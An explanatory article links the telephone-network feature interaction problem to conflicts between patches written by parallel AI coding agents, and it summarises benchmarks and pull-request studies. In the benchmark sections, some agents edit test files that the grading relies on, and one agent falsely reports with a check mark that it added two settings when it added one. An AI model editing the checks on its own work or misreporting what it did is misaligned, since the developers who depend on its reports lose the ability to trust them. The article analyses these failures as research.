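# What the feature interaction problem teaches about combining AI-made changes to software

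## What is a feature interaction, and why did telephone networks have so many?

A feature interaction occurs when one feature of a software system changes how another behaves. The problem became notorious in telephone networks. Computers began to control telephone exchanges in the 1960s, which let phone companies sell new features, such as call forwarding and voice mail, by changing software. A feature could work when engineers tested it alone but fail once a subscriber had a second one. Researchers in industry and universities studied the problem for decades, and their work is now relevant to the newer problem of combining the many separate changes that AI programs make to the same code.

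Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, defines a feature as an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose. Zave worked at the telephone company AT&T, and call forwarding is a typical feature in this sense. A system that engineers describe feature by feature has the form

B + F1 + F2 + F3 + …

Here B is the base system, which in telephony is the plain call between two people, and each F is a feature. The plus sign stands for composition, the rule for combining the parts into one system. That rule could be as crude as a programmer inserting new code into the old, or as strict as a scheme that runs features in a fixed order. Under some rules, unlike in ordinary addition, the grouping matters, so (F1 + F2) + F3 gives a different system from F1 + (F2 + F3).

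In *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, Au and Atlee (1997) say that feature f interacts with feature g if f behaves differently when g is present than when g is absent. Other researchers have written this comparison as a logical condition that software can check. The definition has to include both welcome and unwelcome changes, because a feature exists to modify something. Engineers therefore need to confirm that the interactions they planned happen and find the ones nobody planned.

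### Two calls that go wrong

The review *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) opens with two examples. In the first, one subscriber, Bob, has both call waiting and call forwarding on busy. Call waiting plays a tone when a second call arrives during a conversation, so that Bob can switch to it. Call forwarding on busy diverts calls to another number while Bob's line is in use.

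1. Bob is talking to Ann. Neither feature has anything to do.
2. Carl dials Bob's number, and the exchange finds the line busy.
3. A busy line is the trigger for call waiting and also the trigger for forwarding.
4. If the exchange forwards Carl's call, Bob never hears the tone. If it plays the tone, the other number never rings.

Whatever the exchange does, one of the two features will not work as described, even though the code for each may contain no mistakes.

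In the second example, A has originating call screening, which blocks outgoing calls to numbers on a list, and C's number is on the list. B has call forwarding on busy, which sends incoming calls to C when B's line is busy.

1. A dials B. The screening feature checks B's number, which is not on the list, and lets the call through.
2. B's line is busy, so B's forwarding feature sends the call on to C.
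3. A is now connected to C, the one number that A's screening should have blocked.

Refusing to forward the call would protect A's feature but break B's. Calder and colleagues point out that this case is harder to detect than Bob's because the features can act at different stages of the call and at different places in the network. Someone who looked at only A's subscription or only B's would see nothing wrong.

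Changing the order, so that screening checks the number after forwarding, does not solve the problem. Bredereke (2002), in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements*, shows why with a household where one line has both features. With screening first, a teenager can forward the home phone to a barred number, dial home, and get through. With forwarding first, the exchange blocks that call, but it also blocks every incoming call if the owner has barred long-distance calls and forwards the phone to a friend in a neighbouring town while visiting. Bredereke traces both failures to a change in what a dialled number meant. Before forwarding existed, the number identified the person the caller would reach, and the screening feature relied on that. With forwarding, the two could differ, but nobody revised the features that assumed they were the same.

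### Why telephony was so exposed

All telephone features modify one service, the call, so they often respond to the same few events, such as a busy line, an unanswered call or a hang-up. Different developers also add features at different times, and usually test each one alone or with a single service. Many features are optional, and subscribers can switch them on and off from day to day, so the running system may be a combination that no engineer has ever assembled.

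The number of feature combinations grows much faster than the number of features, because n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ possible subsets. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, counted the recorded interactions among eight common features, including call waiting, three-way calling and the emergency number 911. Griffeth worked at Bellcore, the research company of the regional US phone companies. Of the 28 pairs, 20 had at least one specified interaction, for a total of 37 interactions. The industry had already documented these interactions, often with a rule for what the exchange should do, so the count measures how many decisions engineers had to make, not how many calls failed. It also covers only popular features, which may overlap more than obscure ones. According to Bredereke, switches held hundreds of features by 2002, and 300 features form 44,850 pairs, not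 counting combinations of three or more.

For a while, phone companies handled feature interactions by hand. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), from Bell Labs, describes how designers worked out how a new feature related to each existing one. Automatic callback, for instance, rings a caller back when a busy line becomes free. The designers decided that a caller could not use it on someone with call waiting, unless that person already had a call waiting. This rule makes sense because call waiting normally suppresses the busy signal that automatic callback depends on.

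This worked while features were few and mostly came from the company that built the exchange. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* (Reiff-Marganiec, 2002) describes why it stopped working. Customers expected more features, and operators wanted to sell them quickly because basic service was becoming less profitable. The exchange software had grown over years or decades, and its documentation was often out of date. Then governments opened the telephone market to competition. Features from rival vendors now had to run together, but the vendors kept their code secret, and an operator might not encounter a new feature until it was already running. Under those conditions, nobody could go through the list feature by feature.

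### Zave's eight causes

Zave's sheet lists eight common causes of interaction. It also has a long, separate list of examples, many of which fit more than one cause.

- Some features make exceptions to more general ones. A feature called Quiet Time asks every caller whether the call is urgent and disconnects those who say no. Suppose the subscriber has also set up selective forwarding so that one particular person can always get through. If Quiet Time acts first, that person may be cut off.
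- The people on a call can have conflicting goals. One subscribes to a feature that hides her number, and the person she is calling subscribes to a feature that displays it.
- The same condition can have several treatments, as with Bob's busy line.
- One feature can fill a role to which another refers. A doctor calls patients from home, and an identification feature shows them the number of the medical role instead of the home number. When a patient calls that number back, a second feature finds the doctor wherever she is. Here the interaction is a good one.
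- Engineers reuse protocols designed for two parties in calls among more. Carol is talking to Bob and uses three-way calling to add Alice. The ringing tone for Alice's phone arrives when a conversation is already under way, some component discards it as an error, and Carol hears nothing and gives up.
- Features rest on assumptions about technology, which changes. A call-waiting feature from the days of voice-only calls puts every channel on hold. On a video call it interrupts the picture as well, although only the sound needed to stop.
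- Features compete for a shared resource. Au and Atlee describe an exchange that allots each line one bridge, the equipment that supports a second call. Call waiting and three-way calling both need it, so a subscriber who has used call waiting to answer a second caller cannot then start a three-way call.
- One signal can have several meanings. A traveller uses a credit-card calling service to collect voice mail and presses "#", a command on many voice-mail systems. The card service interprets the same key as an instruction to end the call and start another.

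An ordinary telephone could send few signals because it had only twelve buttons and a hook switch. Griffeth counted four meanings for a quick press of the hook, called a "flash", depending on context: get a dial tone for a new call, add a party, swap the active call for the held one, or drop the last person added. The software usually avoided the ambiguity by turning off one of the features, and subscribers had to learn which. Bredereke once had a calling card that required a two-second press of "#", which in effect created a new signal, but only a limited number of signals can be added that way.

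Of the eight causes, Zave expected only the overloaded signals to become less of a problem when telephony moved to the internet. Shared resources, outdated assumptions and people who want different things also occur in other systems, so the lessons from telephone networks may apply there too.

### Wanted interactions

Much of the research treats an interaction as a fault by definition. Zave objects strongly, and her best counterexample is a set of features she calls busy treatments, which deal with a busy line by forwarding the call, interrupting the conversation, trying again later or offering voice mail. Each treatment has an action, a condition that enables it and a priority. Under the composition rule, the system responds to a busy line by performing only the action of the enabled treatment with the highest priority.

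For example, treatment B1 might offer voice mail when its enabling condition, E1, holds. An engineer then adds B2, which has higher priority and forwards the call when condition E2 holds. When both conditions hold, the system forwards the call and does not offer voice mail, even though B1 is described as offering it whenever E1 holds. This is an interaction by Au and Atlee's test, because B1 behaves differently when B2 is present, but it is also what the designer intended.

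Without the priority rule, the engineer who adds B2 must go back and rewrite B1's condition as "E1 and not E2". Adding a third treatment with higher priority changes that condition to "E1 and not E2 and not E3", and requires rewriting B2's condition too. With the rule, engineers can add a feature without editing the old ones, and the interaction between features is what makes this possible. Someone still has to set the priorities, such as deciding that forwarding outranks voice mail.

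That decision can depend on facts outside the system. In another of Zave's examples, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, a call to Alice should go on to Carol's phone, because Bob is there. But if Bob is on holiday, Carol is his secretary and Alice is borrowing his office, the call should stop at the phone on his desk. The settings are identical in both cases, so nobody could work out which behaviour is right from the software alone. They would also need to know why Alice and Bob each turned forwarding on.

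In *WIFI*, a talk whose title stands for "What is a feature interaction?", Böhm, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) still sort interactions into wanted and unwanted. They start from a textbook definition of an interaction as behaviour that one cannot easily deduce from the features taken separately. This definition is narrower than Au and Atlee's test, and an engineer who had read the priority rule might say that the busy treatments do not meet the definition.

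### How the field developed

Accounts differ on when the industry recognised the problem. Zave's *About Feature Interaction* dates this to the early 1980s. Reiff-Marganiec and Bredereke put it towards the end of the decade, and Dagstuhl's *Feature Interactions* (2014), the report of a research seminar in Germany, describes a crisis in the late 1980s. The phone companies were probably dealing with interactions internally for some years before the subject had a name. Reiff-Marganiec credits the term "feature interaction problem" to a 1989 conference paper by Bowen and colleagues. The first in an international series of workshops took place in 1992, and five more had followed by 2000.

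The field soon had a shared set of test cases. In *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993) collected typical interactions so that anyone proposing a solution could show how much of the problem it covered. (IN is the "intelligent network", a design meant to let many suppliers add telephone features quickly.) They grouped the examples by cause, reasoning that problems with the same cause may have the same solution. The causes were broken assumptions, limits of the network, and the general difficulties of distributed systems, such as two components acting at the same moment.

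A longer version followed in 1994. It has 22 numbered examples, which Au and Atlee count as 23 interactions among 19 features and a handful of services. It also sorts the examples by how many users and network components they involve. The largest group has eight examples with several users and several components, like the call from A to B that ends at C. Only five examples involve one user and one component.

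The benchmark became one of the field's most cited papers, but it is a collection of illustrations and does not show how often each kind of interaction occurred in service. Reiff-Marganiec also disputes some of the entries. For example, he considers a freephone number that does not work from abroad to be a stated limit of the service, not an interaction. By 2002 the benchmark's authors had told him they thought it was out of date.

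Cameron and Velthuijsen (1993), in *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems*, divided the possible responses into avoidance, detection and resolution. Avoidance means designing the system so that harmful interactions do not arise. Detection means finding the ones that arise anyway. Resolution means limiting the damage once an interaction has been found, typically by deciding which feature gives way. Every method they reviewed was a partial solution. Keck and Kuehn (1998), in *The feature and service interaction problem in telecommunications systems*, surveyed a decade of work and argued that no single approach could suffice because the sources of interaction are too different. For example, some interactions arise because two customers' requirements conflict, and others because equipment is in short supply.

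Calder and colleagues also distinguish off-line methods, which work on features that engineers are still designing, from on-line methods, which act while the features run. On-line methods became more attractive as competing vendors stopped sharing their designs. By 2014 researchers had found interactions in cars, web services and many other systems, and the Dagstuhl organisers judged the general problem far from solved. They thought the telephone solutions had been very successful but relied on assumptions that hold for telephone networks and often fail elsewhere.

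### From features to patches

Ordinary software has the same kind of bug. Wayne's *Feature Interaction Bugs* describes one from a real product, lightly disguised. A website refuses to register anyone with a throwaway email address, because spammers use them. Its developers later add two features, one that lets users change their address and one that resends the confirmation message on request. A spammer registers with a normal address, changes it to a throwaway one, asks for the message again, and confirms. The site has now validated a throwaway address, which violates an invariant, the programmer's term for a condition that must stay true throughout a system. The tests of the individual parts all pass, and removing either feature fixes the bug.

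Coding agents increasingly write such changes. A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and tests code over many steps with little human help. Given a task such as "let users change their email address", it produces a patch, which is a set of edits to the code base. Several agents can work at once, each on its own copy of the code, and their patches are then merged into one version. A version-control program such as Git does most of the merging automatically by comparing each edited copy with the version from which both started. It accepts a change to a passage that only one patch edited, but if two patches edit the same lines in different ways, it stops and reports a textual conflict, which a person or another agent must resolve. In Zave's notation, the existing code is B, the patches are F1 and F2, and the merge is the plus sign, but this merge works on lines of text and has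 no rules about behaviour. Two patches can therefore merge cleanly and still form a semantic conflict, in which each works alone but the combination does the wrong thing. If one agent had written the change-of-address feature and another the resend button, in separate files, Git would have merged them without a warning and the spam problem would have returned.

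## How do AI-made changes that work alone fail together?

Two patches usually fail together because one changes something the other relies on. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example with two coding agents. Both start from the same code, a service that reads and writes prices directly in a database, and neither sees the other's work.

Agent A makes price lookups faster with a cache, which keeps a copy of each price after the first lookup and returns the copy from then on. A also edits the existing update function so that changing a price deletes its copy. Agent B adds a bulk update, which writes many new prices to the database at once. Each patch works, and Git merges the two without a textual conflict. The merged service can then go wrong as follows:

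1. The database lists item x at 100, and the cache is empty.
2. Someone looks up x. The service reads 100 from the database and keeps a copy.
3. A bulk update changes x to 80 in the database but leaves the copy alone.
4. Someone looks up x again, and the service returns the copy, 100, when the right price is 80.

Together, the two changes break the invariant that every change to a price must also delete its cached copy. Agent A introduced this rule and applied it to the only function that changed prices at the time. Agent B worked from code without a cache, where changing a price only required writing to the database. Bredereke traced the failure of telephone call screening to the same kind of outdated assumption. The price bug is hard to notice because the service does not crash and 100 looks like any other price.

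### Counting interactions with tests

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE to measure such failures. They run the same tests on patch A alone, on patch B alone and on the merged code. If F_A, F_B and F_AB are the sets of tests that fail in each case, the measure is

Δ = |F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|

Δ is the number of tests that fail on the merged code but don't fail with either patch alone. The two patches stay the same, so the result cannot depend on how well an agent does at a second attempt. The measure is close to Au and Atlee's definition of a feature interaction, but it leaves out wanted interactions and any harm that the tests do not cover. The size of Δ also means little by itself, because one defect can make several tests fail.

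The first grading method produced false interactions. It ran only B's tests on patch B, but ran the tests for both tasks on the merged code. If B broke one of A's tests by itself but passed its own, the failure appeared only in the merged code and looked like a result of combining the patches. Some agents had also edited the test files, which could keep the benchmark's tests from running properly. Xia and colleagues fixed both problems by discarding those edits and running every test in all three cases. Among patches for real tasks from Django, a popular framework for building websites, nearly all the apparent interactions disappeared, leaving one in 834 runs.

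The corrected formula may miss real conflicts. A test that catches the stale price has to call the bulk update, which does not exist in the code with only A's patch, so the test fails on A alone and the formula excludes it. The formula excludes most tests of newly added functions for the same reason, so a low Δ on real tasks is weaker evidence of compatibility than it seems. For the constructed tasks on Django's own functions, Xia and colleagues describe a simpler criterion: the agent's patch passes alone, merges cleanly and then fails.

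### Breaking a function that another patch calls

In the simplest of STALE's constructed tasks, an agent wrote new code that used four made-up helpers (small functions that other code calls), while a script changed up to four of them. The script renamed a helper, gave it a new required argument, or changed the type of value it returned. With renames and new arguments, an agent that could not see the script's changes failed on exactly as many helpers as the script had changed, in every trial. When Xia and colleagues gave the agent a message of about 130 tokens (words or pieces of words) describing the change, the average number of failures across all three kinds of change fell from 2.50 to 0.04.

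They next made the same kinds of change to 12 real Django helpers. One of these, phone2numeric, turns the letters in a phone number into digits. The scripted patch renamed it, while the language model GPT-5.5 wrote a function that strips spaces and hyphens from a number and then calls the helper. The new function worked alone and merged cleanly, but the merged code crashed because the function still used the helper's old name. They tried each of the 36 combinations of helper and change three times, and 105 of the 108 runs failed after the merge. When the agent received an accurate description of the finished change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded. Some of the other 19 failed because the agent, when told about a new required argument, edited the helper itself and caused a textual conflict.

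The 97% failure rate is unsurprising, because the agent had to call a helper whose changes it couldn't see. The recovery is more informative, because it shows that the model could nearly always write compatible code once it knew what had changed. But all three changes affect how other code calls a function or what it gets back, so a single test that runs the new code will usually expose them. None of them resembles the price cache example, where every function kept its name, arguments and result type.

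### When agents write both patches

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote both changes. The paper's benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 tasks from 11 open-source projects. Each task pairs a requirement from an existing set of programming problems with a new requirement that a different developer might want. The researchers wrote 27 tasks by hand, generated the other 128 with a language model, and reviewed all of them.

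In the 85 "contradictory" tasks, both requirements involve changing the same code, and solutions written separately do not combine. Despite the name, a single program can satisfy both requirements. For example, Ansible, a tool for managing servers, has a function that checks whether a string is a valid variable name. One requirement makes the rules stricter, so that the function rejects accented letters and reserved words such as "True". The other adds an option to accept dotted names such as foo.bar. A natural solution to the first replaces the old function body that a natural solution to the second builds on. The joint solution splits a dotted name at the dots and applies the stricter rules to each piece.

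In the 70 "complementary" tasks, one change produces something that the other uses, so the two have to agree on an interface. For example, Vuls, a program that looks for security holes, identifies network devices by standard codes. One change must produce the hardware code for a certain family of switches, and the other must read that code and choose the matching software codes, so neither is much use for those switches without the other.

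Mediratta and colleagues checked that the tasks had these properties. For a contradictory task, the original code had to fail both sides' tests, and each side's reference solution had to pass its own. The two reference solutions had to fail the combined tests both when applied one after the other and when merged with Git, and a solution reconciled by hand had to pass them. For a complementary task, each reference solution had to fail a joint test by itself, and the two together had to pass it.

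They ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. They also ran three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on all 155 tasks, using each model inside two coding programs. The table gives joint success, the share of tasks in which the final code met both requirements. The open-weight figures are averages over the six combinations of model and program. They include a harder batch of tasks that Opus 4.8 was not run on, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

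| Set-up | Contradictory, Opus 4.8 | Contradictory, open-weight | Complementary, Opus 4.8 | Complementary, open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 60% | 86% | 72% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 19% | 57% | 53% |
| In parallel, aware of each other | 26% | 19% | 60% | 58% |
| In parallel, able to exchange messages | 20% | 24% | 63% | 66% |
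| In parallel, with messages and the other's requirement | 56% | 48% | 83% | 71% |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 60% | 77% | 71% |

For Opus 4.8, the rise from 16% to 26% when agents knew of each other was not statistically significant, and neither was the fall to 20% with messages, so both could be chance. The gap between one agent and two parallel agents was significant for both kinds of task, and on contradictory tasks it also appeared in all six open-weight combinations.

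Poor coding by the individual agents explains little of that gap. In another set-up, each parallel agent could run the tests for its own requirement while it worked. On contradictory tasks with Opus 4.8, each agent's patch passed its own tests 98% of the time, but the combined code met both requirements only 38% of the time. A single agent given both requirements and both sets of tests met both requirements 98% of the time.

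### Conflicts that Git reports and conflicts that it misses

Contradictory and complementary tasks tend to fail differently. Mediratta and colleagues examined every failed parallel run by Opus 4.8. In 58% of the contradictory failures, each patch passed its own tests but no way of combining them worked, and 98% of those cases produced a textual conflict. Among the complementary failures, 53% merged cleanly and then failed because the two halves didn't match on a name, a function's arguments or the shape of the data. For instance, one half might return a list when the other needs a dictionary.

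Textual conflicts are easier to catch, but someone still has to resolve them. ParallACT counts a run as successful if the code works after applying both patches in turn, after a Git merge, or after a small language model has tried to resolve the conflicts. That model is not given the two requirements, and for Opus 4.8 it raised success on contradictory tasks only from 14% to 16% when the agents were unaware of each other. In a real project, a developer or a capable agent could read both requirements and write the joint solution, much as the single agent did in 62% of cases. The 16% therefore measures how often parallel work combines without further effort, and most of the remaining 84% would not reach users as broken software. Clean merges that produce broken code are more dangerous, because only a test of the combined behaviour would stop them.

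A clean merge can also lose work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one agent was to rotate photographs upright and the other was to crop them afterwards. Both agents agreed on the order and expected no conflict. Their patches merged cleanly, but the merged function contained only the cropping code, and a test failed because an image was 640 pixels wide and 480 high instead of 480 wide and 640 high.

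### Why messages helped so little

An accurate message prevented failure in most of STALE's runs, while a message channel did little to help ParallACT's agents. The main reason is that STALE's message described a finished change exactly, and the agent had it before writing any code. Agents working in parallel can only describe plans or unfinished work, and they have to remember to check for replies.

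The agents in ParallACT usually tried to coordinate. Mediratta and colleagues found that messages went both ways in 94% of Opus 4.8's runs, and most agents sent one before editing anything. But recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and read only 21 to 23% before their own first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished. An agent had often written the clashing code before it learned of the clash.

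On contradictory tasks, the agents agreed on something concrete in 59% of runs, such as who would edit a function or what its arguments would be. Of those runs, 61% still ended in a textual conflict. Sometimes both agents wrote the agreed design into the same function but used different variable names or quotation marks, which Git treats as a conflict even though the two versions mean the same thing. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other.

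Messages worked better when each agent also had the other's requirement, which raised success on contradictory tasks to 56%. In 85% of those conversations, the agents assigned the disputed code to one agent, and conflicts fell from about two-thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an assigned owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew, so part of the improvement came from no longer working in parallel.

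CooperBench had already found a similar pattern with older models. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents are each asked to add a feature to the same library. Unlike the agents in ParallACT's basic set-up, they are told they have a partner. With GPT-5, one agent working alone completed both features in 315 tasks, but two agents working in parallel succeeded in only 183. Letting the GPT-5 agents message each other raised their success rate from 14% to 20% under an ordinary Git merge. With more forgiving merge methods, the rate was 28% whether or not they exchanged messages. The messages had helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, but the more forgiving methods could largely resolve those overlaps without them.

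Khatua and colleagues distinguish agreeing on where to edit from agreeing on what the code should do. In one run on Jinja, a tool for generating web pages, the agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, almost all about files and line numbers. Both were extending a function that groups items. One had to add an option, off by default, for treating capital and small letters as different. The other agent reported the option as on by default, and neither noticed the discrepancy.

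To find out why pairs failed, they read 50 failed runs by hand:

- In 42%, one agent had announced its work clearly, but the other carried on as if that work were not happening.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised.
- In 26%, communication itself broke down, for example because a direct question got no answer.

In one case, an agent said it would add two new settings, a fallback processor and a maximum batch size, to a shared function, and later reported with a check mark that it had. The merged function had only the fallback processor, and the tests failed when they used the maximum batch size. The agent's partner could not have checked the claim, because each agent was working on its own copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents exchange details a partner can verify, such as the exact first line of a function.

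*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) describes a small experiment in which specific instructions made a large difference. One agent changed an invoice's amount from dollars to cents and renamed the field, while another wrote code that added up invoices. The patches merged cleanly, but the total was wrong unless the second agent used the new field. All 15 runs with Opus 4.8 failed with only a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file, and all 15 succeeded with exact instructions about the new field and a fixed merging order. The experiment covered a single scenario, and Muku was testing his own tool.

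How much agents lose by working in pairs also depends on how they organise their work. With Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent succeeded on 26 of 47 CooperBench tasks and an ordinary pair on 13, but a pair using the coordination system in *Relic* (2026) succeeded on 28.

### Working one after the other

In ParallACT, letting one agent finish before the other began helped most. For Opus 4.8, this raised success on contradictory tasks from 16% to 54% and used almost the same number of tokens as parallel work. The second agent could see the first one's code, so it didn't need a message describing it. In the Ansible example, Opus 4.8 failed in every parallel set-up, even when each agent knew the other's requirement, but succeeded whenever the agents worked one after the other.

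Taking turns can also fail, because the second agent may delete the first one's work. Mediratta and colleagues call a hand-off an overwrite if the receiving agent removes at least half the lines its predecessor has just added. On contradictory tasks, 23% of hand-offs were overwrites, compared with 5% on complementary ones. The first requirement survived in 37% of the runs with overwrites and in 73% of those without.

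Showing the second agent the edit history raised overwrites from 15% to 30% of hand-offs, although the researchers had expected it to prevent them. The agents' transcripts suggest a reason. When the history showed that another agent had recently written some code, the second agent often mistook that code for a failed attempt at its own task and replaced it. Without the history, it sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing program and built on it. In terms of Zave's formula, the agent was more careful with code that looked like the base system than with code that looked like someone's feature.

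The order also mattered, at least for the open-weight models, which succeeded on contradictory tasks 60% of the time in one order and 46% in the other.

Mediratta and colleagues doubt that taking turns can work for large teams, because the hundredth agent would have to wait for 99 others. The objection is weaker if only agents working on related code have to take turns. But someone must then know in advance which tasks are related, and the price cache shows that two patches can depend on each other without editing the same function.

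### Sub-agents that share one job

A single user's request can cause similar problems. Some coding programs let a main agent split a large job among sub-agents that work at the same time. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three of these programs, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, on 354 tasks, both with and without sub-agents. They then read the full record of all 1,062 runs with sub-agents and found 804 coordination problems in 650 of them.

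| Kind of problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files and merging | 267 | A sub-agent replaced files that the main agent had already written and built |
| Managing sub-agents at work | 233 | The main agent allowed two hours for a batch of work, but the whole task had a limit of 40 minutes |
| Dividing up the work | 229 | Five sub-agents received parts of a package, but none received its core module |
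| Passing on information | 75 | One sub-agent returned file permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text |

Only some of these are feature interactions. A job that runs out of time, or has no one assigned to its core module, would fail even if all the finished parts fitted together. The clearest interactions are the 213 cases in which agents wrote to the same or related files at once. Another 54 cases involved the surrounding environment. In one run, two sub-agents each created test files in a temporary folder with the same name, which made the folder a shared resource, like the single bridge on a telephone line. One sub-agent deleted and replaced the other's files, and the other carried on testing with the wrong ones.

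Missing agreements about interfaces were the main cause of ParallACT's complementary failures but accounted for only 5 of the 804 problems. This is probably because a main agent starts with the whole job and can define the shared parts before handing out the rest. The two counts also measure different things, since Li and colleagues recorded problems that arose during a run, including some that the main agent later repaired. In the example of the replaced files, the final program passed its test.

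Splitting the work helped on some large jobs. On the benchmark with the longest jobs, Claude Code fully solved 6 of 28 tasks with sub-agents, up from 2 without them. On short bug fixes, using sub-agents lowered its success rate from 83% to 59%. When sub-agents helped, they often worked on clearly separate parts or checked the main agent's work, and the main agent had time to use the results.

### What constructed tasks leave out

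The researchers checked that one program could meet both requirements in every ParallACT and CooperBench task. Telephone engineers sometimes faced requirements that couldn't both be met, as when a caller wanted to hide her number and the person she called wanted to see it. The benchmarks therefore test whether agents can find a compatible design, and leave out cases where someone has to decide which requirement takes priority.

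They also deal almost entirely with pairs. In a small trial on 46 CooperBench tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. The trial does not show how much of this drop came from failures that need three changes at once, and how much came from there being more pairs of changes that could clash.

Constructed tasks also can't show how often such failures happen in ordinary work. That depends on how many pairs of patches are related closely enough to clash and how often those pairs fail. The benchmarks measure only the failure rate, because their designers chose the pairs. Suppose that one pair of patches in a thousand resembled ParallACT's contradictory tasks. Any given pair would almost certainly be fine, but 50 patches awaiting a merge form 1,225 pairs. If 84% of the contradictory pairs failed, as they did for unaware agents running Opus 4.8, the batch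 would contain about one failure on average.

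## How often do AI-made changes break each other in real projects?

The one-in-a-thousand figure was an assumption, and researchers are still some way from measuring the real one. Some of their evidence concerns agents that work at the same time without seeing each other's patches. The rest concerns agents that extend code that earlier patches have changed. These later agents can read all the earlier changes, so they tend to break things for different reasons.

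### Changes made at the same time

As well as constructing conflicts, Xia and colleagues looked for them among real Django tasks. They collected 685 accepted pull requests, which are requests for a project's maintainers to merge a patch into the main version. From these they formed 4,262 pairs in which both patches edited at least one file in common. They kept a pair only if the two human-written patches merged without a textual conflict on a shared starting version, and if each task's tests failed on that version and passed once that task's patch was applied.

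This left 417 pairs. A GPT-5-class model then solved the two tasks in each pair separately, once with each of two coding programs, for a total of 834 runs. Only one interaction appeared, as a single failing test. The newer GPT-5.5 produced no such failure in 72 runs on the most closely related pairs.

One in 834, or about 0.1%, is a low rate for patches that edit the same file, which should clash more often than most. But the two checks had already removed many of the pairs most likely to clash. In a sample batch, 36% of candidates were removed because the human patches conflicted textually. Another third failed the check on the tests, which can happen when one developer has already built on the other's work. In a pair concerning HTTP headers, for example, the later patch started from code that already contained a helper function from the earlier one.

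Xia and colleagues suspect that development and review had already made the surviving patches compatible. In one pair, the first patch changed the arguments of a database function and the second added code that calls it. The patches were compatible because the first only added to what the function accepted. If it had broken existing calls, a reviewer or a failing test would probably have led to a fix before the patch was merged.

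However, nobody had reviewed the agents' patches, so review can only have affected which tasks were in the sample and which tests were used. The result therefore mainly supports the conclusion that when people's separate solutions to two tasks fit together, agents' separate solutions usually do too. It provides little evidence about tasks where people's solutions clashed. It also provides little evidence about new functions, because the scoring formula leaves out most of their tests.

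Pull requests written by agents come closer to the evidence needed. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) covers 33,596 of them from 2,807 open-source projects, from December 2024 to July 2025. OpenAI's Codex wrote about two-thirds, and four other agents wrote the rest. Parallel work was already common, with 79% of the pull requests open at the same time as another agent-written one in the same project. In nearly all such pairs, the same agent product wrote both.

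Ten busy projects accounted for 91% of the pairs of patches, so Xu and colleagues took one or two pairs from each project in their sample and merged each pair with Git. Textual conflicts occurred in 119 of 601 pairs by the same agent (19.8%) and 48 of 115 pairs by different agents (41.7%). The conflicts often involved more than a few lines. In 27% of the conflict reports, one patch had edited a file that the other deleted, and in 15% both had created the same file with different contents.

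Three months later, in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, the same researchers no longer claimed that mixing agents causes more conflicts (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026). They could compare a same-agent pair with a mixed pair in 60 projects. The same-agent pair conflicted in 17 of them and the mixed pair in 26, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

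They also found that in 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs, the two patches had no file in common. This can happen when the patches start from different versions:

1. Agent A starts from Monday's version of the code and edits a function.
2. On Tuesday, a developer edits the same function in the main version.
3. Agent B starts from Wednesday's version and works on a different file.
4. Git compares both branches with Monday's version, the last one they share. B's branch includes Tuesday's edit, so Git reports a conflict with A.

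In this example, A would conflict with the main version even if B did not exist. Subramanian and colleagues tried to rebuild the 79 pairs with both patches applied to the same starting version. They succeeded with 48, all of which merged cleanly, so at most 119 of the 167 conflicts were between the two patches themselves. Falling behind the main version is also a common problem. *AgenticFlict* (2026), a dataset by Ogenrwot and Businge, covers conflicts between agents' pull requests and the version they were meant to merge into. Xu and colleagues give its overall conflict rate as 27.67%, and larger pull requests conflicted more often.

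Most pairs of simultaneous pull requests are largely unrelated. Subramanian and colleagues had file lists for 577,045 pairs, and 7.4% of them had a file in common. In about a third of those, the shared files were all documentation, configuration or similar, which leaves roughly 5% of all pairs with source code in common. Pull requests that change different files can still interfere with each other, though. Among 6,945 pairs with nearly identical titles, which may be two attempts at the same job, 80% had no file in common.

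The follow-up also gives some evidence that the history of accepted changes hides conflicts. The researchers repeated 5,936 merges between pairs of accepted pull requests that had edited the same source file, and 1,252 (21%) produced a textual conflict. These patches coexist in the projects' current code, so someone must have dealt with many of the conflicts. In a smaller sample, about three-quarters of the conflicting passages ended up as one side's version or as both versions together, and the rest needed a different resolution.

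### Failures after a clean merge

Neither study built the merged code or ran its tests. Xu and colleagues call their textual conflict rate a lower bound on all conflicts because, they say, build and semantic conflicts can't occur until a textual conflict has. This contradicts their own definition of a build conflict, in which the patches merge without a textual conflict but the result fails to compile. They may have meant that a textual merge has to succeed before anyone can compile or test the result, which is true.

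A simpler reason to treat 19.8% as a lower bound is that any failures after a clean merge would add to the textual conflicts. But the later finding about starting versions weakens this argument, because some of those conflicts were not between the two patches. The rate of real clashes between patches could therefore be higher or lower than 19.8%.

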